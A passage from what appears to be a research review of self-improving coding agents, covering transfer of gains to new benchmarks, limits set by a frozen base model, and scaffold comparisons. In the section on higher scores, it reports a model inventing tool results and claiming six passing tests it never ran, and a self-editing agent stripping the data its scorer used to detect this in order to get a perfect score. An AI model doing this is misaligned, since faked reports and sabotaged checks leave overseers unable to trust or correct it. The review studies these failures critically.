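The best transferred agent beat the best hand-designed one by 25.9 points on GSM8K, compared with 14.4 points on the math benchmark used in the search. A lucky choice of agent can't explain the larger lead on GSM8K, but the two benchmarks are closely related because the search used translated GSM8K problems.

On reading tasks, the transferred agents gained about 5 to 6 points, less than half of the 13.6 points gained by searching on reading directly. On MMLU, they were no better than the hand-designed agents. Searching directly on MMLU had also produced only a small gain, so this result may be due more to the benchmark than to poor transfer.

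### A large gain that mostly stayed behind

The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot agents were tested on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual, which has issues from projects in nine programming languages. The tasks were picked using ChatGPT.

| Agent | Polyglot (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8 | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| From the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
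| From the Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2 | 26.7 | 55.0 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent had gained 27 points on Polyglot, but on the new benchmarks it solved one task fewer in total than the starting agent. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent solved 14 more of the 120 tasks than the starting agent, a gain of 12 points, compared with 42 on Polyglot.

This weakness did not show up on other Polyglot tasks. The same agent solved 93.3% of the full Polyglot benchmark, almost exactly its score on the subset, and at least 90% of the tasks in each language. Testing an agent on new tasks from the same benchmark can therefore rule out a lucky score, but it doesn't show that the agent has become a better programmer in general.

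The agent's design suggests why so much of the gain did not carry over to SWE-bench. The agent reads a task's test files, lists the exact names and error messages they require, and writes code to match. It then runs the tests and repairs its code up to five times. This works well when the available tests specify the task precisely. On SWE-bench, the tests that define a correct fix are hidden, so the agent has much less information to work from.

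*Mendel Gödel Machine* states that agents had no access to private tests, so they apparently use the tests in their own working copies. It is unclear how closely these match the tests that determine the Polyglot score.

### Higher scores without better performance

Held-out tasks can't correct a faulty scoring method. The flaw behind the Self-Taught Optimizer's "accuracy" of over 1,000% would have inflated its score on new parity problems too. That error was at least easy to spot, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

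In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool when the conversation was very long. In one log, it reported six passing tests it had never run. In a separate search meant to reduce this behavior, Zhang and colleagues tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. Scores ranged from 0 to 2, based on whether the log showed signs of invented tool use and whether the model used real tools.

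One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two edits but still invented results. It had removed the information the scoring program needed to detect them, despite an instruction to leave that information alone. Another agent scored 1.67 without interfering with detection, and it invented results less often than before. Selecting the highest score would have favored the first agent.

The agents couldn't see the scoring code while editing themselves, but this kind of cheating still occurred. Zhang and colleagues found that it was more common when the agents could see the code. Finding the cheating required inspecting the agent's edits.

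### Newer tests

Wang and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with newer models, as did ELITE's developers, and its scores rose again in both cases. But both teams measured the gain on the tasks that guided the search, so the results don't show how much of it would carry over to other tasks.

*SEAR* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, describes research that attributes a substantial share of apparent self-improvement to lucky draws. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring agents on held-out tasks throughout a run, not only at the end, under a fixed total budget. This would show whether later edits still help on new tasks after they stop raising the search score, or still raise the search score after they stop helping on new tasks. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) supports such tests by generating new tasks from templates at a chosen difficulty.

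*SelfSearch* (2026) avoids the selection problem in a different way, by having agents edit their own code using records of earlier edits. No benchmark tasks or scores guide the edits, so all the benchmark tasks are held out. The average agent, not just the best one, beat the starting agent in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Picking a lucky winner can't raise an average over all the agents, so this is good evidence that self-modification can produce real gains.

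*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests whether gains transfer to more distant problems. Its agents improved on one set of research tasks and then worked on benchmarks outside that set, including the core of a physics-based weather-forecasting model. The gains carried over, and some of the largest were in weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the original set.

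The experimenters tested two evolved versions, numbered 47 and 85. In every weather run, both made the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods and achieved almost the same gain. The later version was not consistently better on the other benchmarks either, so the extra rounds of self-modification had no clear benefit on new tasks.

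## How far the fixed base model limits the curve

An agent can stop improving because the search fails to find a better scaffold or because no better scaffold exists for the frozen model. The agent has reached its ceiling only in the second case. In theory every frozen model has such a ceiling, but nobody has measured it for any of the systems described so far. An agent can also level off well below it, as SICA did on reasoning questions.

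### The argument for a ceiling

Scores have an upper limit. Let V₀ be the starting score, B the highest possible score and ηₜ the expected gain in round t. If every round brings some gain, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

Infinitely many positive gains can have a finite sum only if they shrink toward zero, so returns must diminish eventually.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) applies this to agents with frozen models. It assumes that any given weights W have a highest score, V*(W), that no scaffold built by the model can exceed. It also assumes that a new scaffold can enlarge the set of edits the agent can reach. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before. Gains shrink while the set of reachable edits stays fixed. Enlarging the set may sustain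 them for a time, but the score still can't exceed V*(W). Exceeding that limit requires different weights, which the unrestricted version of Gödel Agent in effect obtained by calling GPT-4o.

The assumption that a highest score V*(W) exists is almost trivial, because that score could be 100%. The model limits the agent only if V*(W) is below 100%, which depends partly on the tools the scaffold may contain. A web search, for example, can supply facts the model never learned.

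In the paper's experiment, agents revised their patches, not their scaffolds. Thirty copies of mini-SWE-agent each had four rounds to fix 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Half ran on Claude Sonnet and half on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. With Sonnet, the three rounds of revision raised the average share of tests passed by 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 percentage points. With Haiku, the gains were 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 points.

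The gains shrink as the argument predicts, but they could shrink even without a ceiling, because solved tasks can't improve and the remaining ones are harder. Human programmers slow down in a similar way. In 9,395 work sessions from before AI tools, each saved set of changes altered about 14% less code than the one before, compared with about 23% less in AI-assisted sessions.

Of the 55 tasks, 23 were failed by a majority of the 30 agents, and at least one was failed by all of them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a vote among agents from one model family can't make up for failures they share. The Haiku agents probably account for most of the majority failures, since Haiku solved only 44% to 49% of the tasks and Sonnet solved 85% to 89%. The failure counts therefore don't show where the better model's limit is.

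The paper also proves that, on any single task, choosing the best answer from several agents can't beat the best agent's ceiling. Over many tasks, different agents can be best on different ones, so several agents together can still beat any one of them. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five human-designed scaffolds that all ran GPT-4o on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 tasks, and the five together solved 184. A system that always recognized the right patch would therefore reach 61% instead of 49% with the same model. Some of the extra 37 tasks may be luck, since five attempts with a single scaffold would also solve more tasks than one attempt.

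Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a decisive experiment but did not run it. One frozen model would work with four scaffolds on the same tasks:

- no tools;
- the ability to run tests;
- the ability to run tests and search the code;
- the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

The experimenters would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share levels off at a higher point with better tools, the tools have let the model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't, but if it levels off at the same point, they have only made the agent faster.

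### One rise, two possible ceilings

The argument doesn't establish when gains have to shrink. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench in 80 iterations, an average of 0.375 points per iteration. An agent that gained exactly that much each time could continue from 50% for another 133 iterations before it reached 100%.

Even a curve that is already bending can fit very different ceilings. Suppose that each iteration multiplies the remaining distance to a ceiling C by the same factor k, which is less than 1. With a starting score of 20%,

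score after t iterations = C − (C − 20) × k^t.

A rise to 50% after 80 iterations fits a ceiling of 52% or 80%, among many others:

| Ceiling C (%) | k | Iteration 24 | Iteration 40 | Iteration 80 | Iteration 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.966 | 38 | 44 | 50 | 52 |
| 80 | 0.991 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 65 |

At iteration 80, the search is nearly finished if the lower ceiling is right, but only halfway to the higher ceiling if that one is right. Yet the two predictions for iteration 40 differ by just 6 points, which is less than the uncertainty of about 12 points either way in a score on 60 tasks.

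In the real run, an agent reached 40.5% by about iteration 24, which seems closer to what the lower ceiling predicts. Fitting the formula to that point and the final 50% gives C ≈ 51%, which is almost certainly too low. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites results from Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a basic setup and 62.2% with a much more elaborate one. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same model family on 200 tasks from that benchmark. Those tasks don't seem much harder than the rest, since OpenHands did about as well on them as on the full set.

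The formula fails because it assumes smooth progress. A single edit, the string-replacement tool, produced much of the early rise in that run. Extrapolating from the curve could not show whether another edit of that size was still to come.

### Limits from computability theory

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks which problems a self-rewriting agent could ever solve, given unlimited time. Lu treats everything the agent can consult, which may include a language model, as a fixed resource A. The class C(A) contains every yes-or-no problem that some program with access to A can solve. Lu proves that an agent can't solve problems outside this class by rewriting its own code, even if it also rewrites the part that does the rewriting.

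This hardly restricts a practical agent, because C(A) is defined without limits on time or memory. The class of an agent that can write and run Python already includes every problem that computers can solve. Lu states that the theory does not limit how much or how fast an agent can improve in practice.

The paper's main result concerns an agent that learns a rule by questioning a teacher and then has to work alone. For example, the rule might be the parity of a hidden subset of three bits, similar to the Self-Taught Optimizer's task but without noise. The agent asks about 011, 101 and 110, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. These answers fit both the parity of the last two bits and the value of the first bit alone. The third question added no information because its answer followed from the first two. Asking about 001 instead would have shown which rule was correct.

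In general, the agent needs as many independent questions as the rule has unknown dimensions, which is three here. It can then prove that it no longer needs the teacher, but only because it knew in advance what form the rule takes. Lu proves that no general method can extract that knowledge from arbitrary program code. So an agent that passes a benchmark may have learned the right procedure but have no way to prove it.

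### Self-improvement with weaker models

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the small open-weight model Mixtral. Average performance rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with both weaker models. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained at least 3%.

With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% on the underlying task, noisy parity, and GPT-4 scored 61%. GPT-4 more often wrote ambitious programs that ran out of time, including one that trained a neural network for a thousand rounds. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 when the models had to rewrite the improver itself.

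GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its improvers replaced random strings with a small probability per line, which usually left a short parity program intact but broke the longer improver. When most proposals did damage, the selection step could also favor an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged, which did no harm but ended all further progress. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly because many of its edits changed only documentation, prompt wording or how results were stored.

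A base model can therefore be good enough for the tasks but not for self-improvement. Live-SWE-agent's large loss with GPT-5 Nano is a similar case. Using a stronger model only for the edits might help, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did this on Polyglot.

### Moving a finished agent to another model

Even when further search no longer improves results with one model, the best scaffold it found may still achieve more with another. Two studies compared the starting and evolved scaffolds on several models without further search. Asterisks mark the models that solved the tasks during the search.

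| System and benchmark | Base model | Starting scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench (200 tasks) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)* | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot (225 tasks) | o3-mini* | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
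| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* | 68.3 | 78.3 | 10.0 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 75.0 | 30.0 |

The design from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so at least part of what kept the original agent at 50% was its model. The same design scored only 33.0% with o3-mini, so a design that suits one model may suit another much less.

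On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold solved only about three more tasks than the starting one with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues take the results on both benchmarks as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but gains of about one point could easily be noise. The search may mostly have fixed problems specific to o3-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) scored 32.0% with the starting scaffold, slightly more than o3-mini reached after 80 iterations of self-modification.

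The largest gains in the table also depend on poor starting scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than its predecessor in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. Most of the 40.5-point gain was therefore available from that scaffold, although the evolved one may still be several points better.

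DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 30-point gain has a similar explanation, as the starting scaffold must have suited this model badly. The model scored 75.0% with the evolved scaffold, but Guo and colleagues measured 75.2% for it in plain mini-SWE-agent, on a larger set of bug fixes. It scored 70.0% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold, which was also evolved on Qwen.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports 96.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an evolved scaffold that had reached 93.3% with the small Qwen model. It gives no score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the starting scaffold, so how much the evolved one helped this model is unknown.

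The same problem affects the Huxley-Gödel Machine's transfer to GPT-5. Wang and colleagues evolved the agent with GPT-5 mini and tested it on the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified. Evolution raised the score with GPT-5 mini by 5.3 points, from 34.8% to 40.1%, and switching the evolved agent to GPT-5 added another 8.7 points, for a score of 48.8%. Without a score for GPT-5 in the starting scaffold, we can't tell whether evolution helped GPT-5 at all. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, the evolved agent also scored 27.0% on SWE-bench-Live Lite, a set of newer issues, where the best earlier leaderboard entry had 24.7%.

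Meta Agent Search offers a broader test, because its transfer experiments include hand-designed agents on every model. The three best agents from the ARC search, all developed with GPT-3.5, went to three other models:

| Base model | Best hand-designed agent (%) | Three discovered agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (used in the search) | 8.0 | 12.7–13.7 |
| Claude Haiku | 6.3 | 5.0–9.7 |
| GPT-4 | 23.0 | 30.0–37.0 |
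| Claude Sonnet | 39.3 | 38.7–48.3 |

The best discovered agent led by 5.7 points with GPT-3.5 and by 14 points with GPT-4. A stronger model can therefore get more out of a design than the model used in the search, perhaps because its criticisms and revisions are more often correct. But the agent that ranked third with GPT-3.5 was the best with all three other models, so transferring only the top agent would have brought much less benefit. Simple chain of thought on Claude Sonnet scored 25.3%, far more than any discovered agent on GPT-3.5.

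### Simple and elaborate scaffolds on current models

If models are becoming good enough to work without much help, the choice of scaffold should matter less for recent models. Several 2026 comparisons test this with ready-made scaffolds, which many researchers call harnesses.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds, so on average the model mattered far more. Pi, a lean scaffold, averaged within 0.01 points of the best scaffold.

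Individual models' scores still varied a lot between scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Some of these differences are in how agents report their work. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but 331 failed only because they did not name the files that supported the choice. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in OpenAI's Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw.

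The differences are larger on harder tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table gives the percentage that three of its five models solved.

| Base model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
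| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |

The lean scaffold was the best for GPT-6 Astra and the worst for Claude Opus 5. With GPT-6 Astra, it cost $4.66 per task, compared with $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness. With Claude Opus 5, it cost $20.28 per task and solved about half as many tasks as OpenHands.

The logs contain some possible reasons. Pi sets no time limit on shell commands. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own, but 34 Pi runs on this and another benchmark hung on a command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, and this ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request without the new text. Kimi K3 did much better in openJiuwen because that scaffold catches more of its malformed requests. Models started almost all the repairs themselves, so the scaffold's main contribution was often a clear error message at the right time.

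A self-rewriting agent could easily add these small features. A search that started with Claude Opus 5 in Pi would have at least 27 points to gain. If it started in OpenHands, it might have little left to gain, though only five scaffolds were tested with this model. How far a curve rises therefore depends heavily on how well the starting scaffold suits the model.

Other comparisons show the same mix of small average differences and large individual ones. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared four scaffolds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Pi had the best average over four models, by 1.3 points, yet MiniMax M3 scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents. On 36 long AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that switching between three scaffold settings changed a model's best score out of three attempts by at most 0.035, and the models ranked in the same order under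 all three.

### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

*Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven scaffolds, gives mixed evidence on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold. The stronger the model, the less the scaffold affected how often it earned most of the credit for a task (correlation −0.73). There was no such trend for full credit (+0.16). A strong model may get most of a task right in any scaffold but still need a suitable one to finish it.

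Starace preregistered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, then tested it with five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files. The data did not support it. On the harder questions, the biggest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. However, the simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two, and all the models ran with their reasoning modes switched off. Both choices could have made the elaborate scaffolds look more useful.

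On research tasks, an elaborate scaffold could even hurt performance. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found that a minimal scaffold beat both Hermes (64.6%) and Claude Code (62.2%) when all three used Claude Opus 4.7. The choice of scaffold mattered less with the weaker MiniMax-M2.7, where every scaffold scored between 56.1% and 58.1%.

### What a model cannot absorb

The history of SWE-bench offers some evidence that scaffolds will become unnecessary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed an elaborate setup to get from 33% to 62.2%. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, three quite different scaffolds score between 73.2% and 77.6% in the survey, and mini-SWE-agent is within a point of the top. Later models also did not consistently benefit from Live-SWE-agent's tool-making instructions.

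The opposing argument is that the weights can't provide some functions, however good the model is. A model can't run a test suite without access to a computer, and it has no record of last week's work unless something stores it. It also makes only one attempt at a problem unless something runs it again.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) provides good evidence for the value of memory. Lewis gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens and 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 43 tasks with the full conversation in its original order, and 72 when the scaffold shortened old tool results and intervened in repetitive or stalled work. Three other models also improved with the same scaffold. But this window is very small by current standards, so the gain with a normal one may be much smaller.

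*Harness Engineering* (2026) reports similar results for a system that evolved its scaffold automatically. The system started with only a shell and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, but the evolved system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3. The scaffold also worked with four families of models. Advice in a prompt is probably the part of a scaffold that a better model needs least.

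How much parallel attempts help depends on how hard the tasks are. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a reliable test identifies a correct result, three independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. At p = 50% this is 87.5%, a gain of 37.5 points. At p = 95% it is almost 100%, a gain of about 5 points. Extra attempts therefore help a better model less on old benchmarks, but they still help on tasks that it solves only half the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because attempts by the same model often fail in the same way.

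Even if no model can absorb these functions, a search over scaffolds may have little to add. A capable model with only a shell can write its own tools, save notes in files and start several attempts in parallel. The scaffold can then add only what the model could do this way but doesn't do unprompted. On SWE-bench Verified, this now seems to add only a few points for the strongest models. A good scaffold still added much more on Terminal-Bench 4, where the best combination of model and scaffold solved 60% of the tasks.
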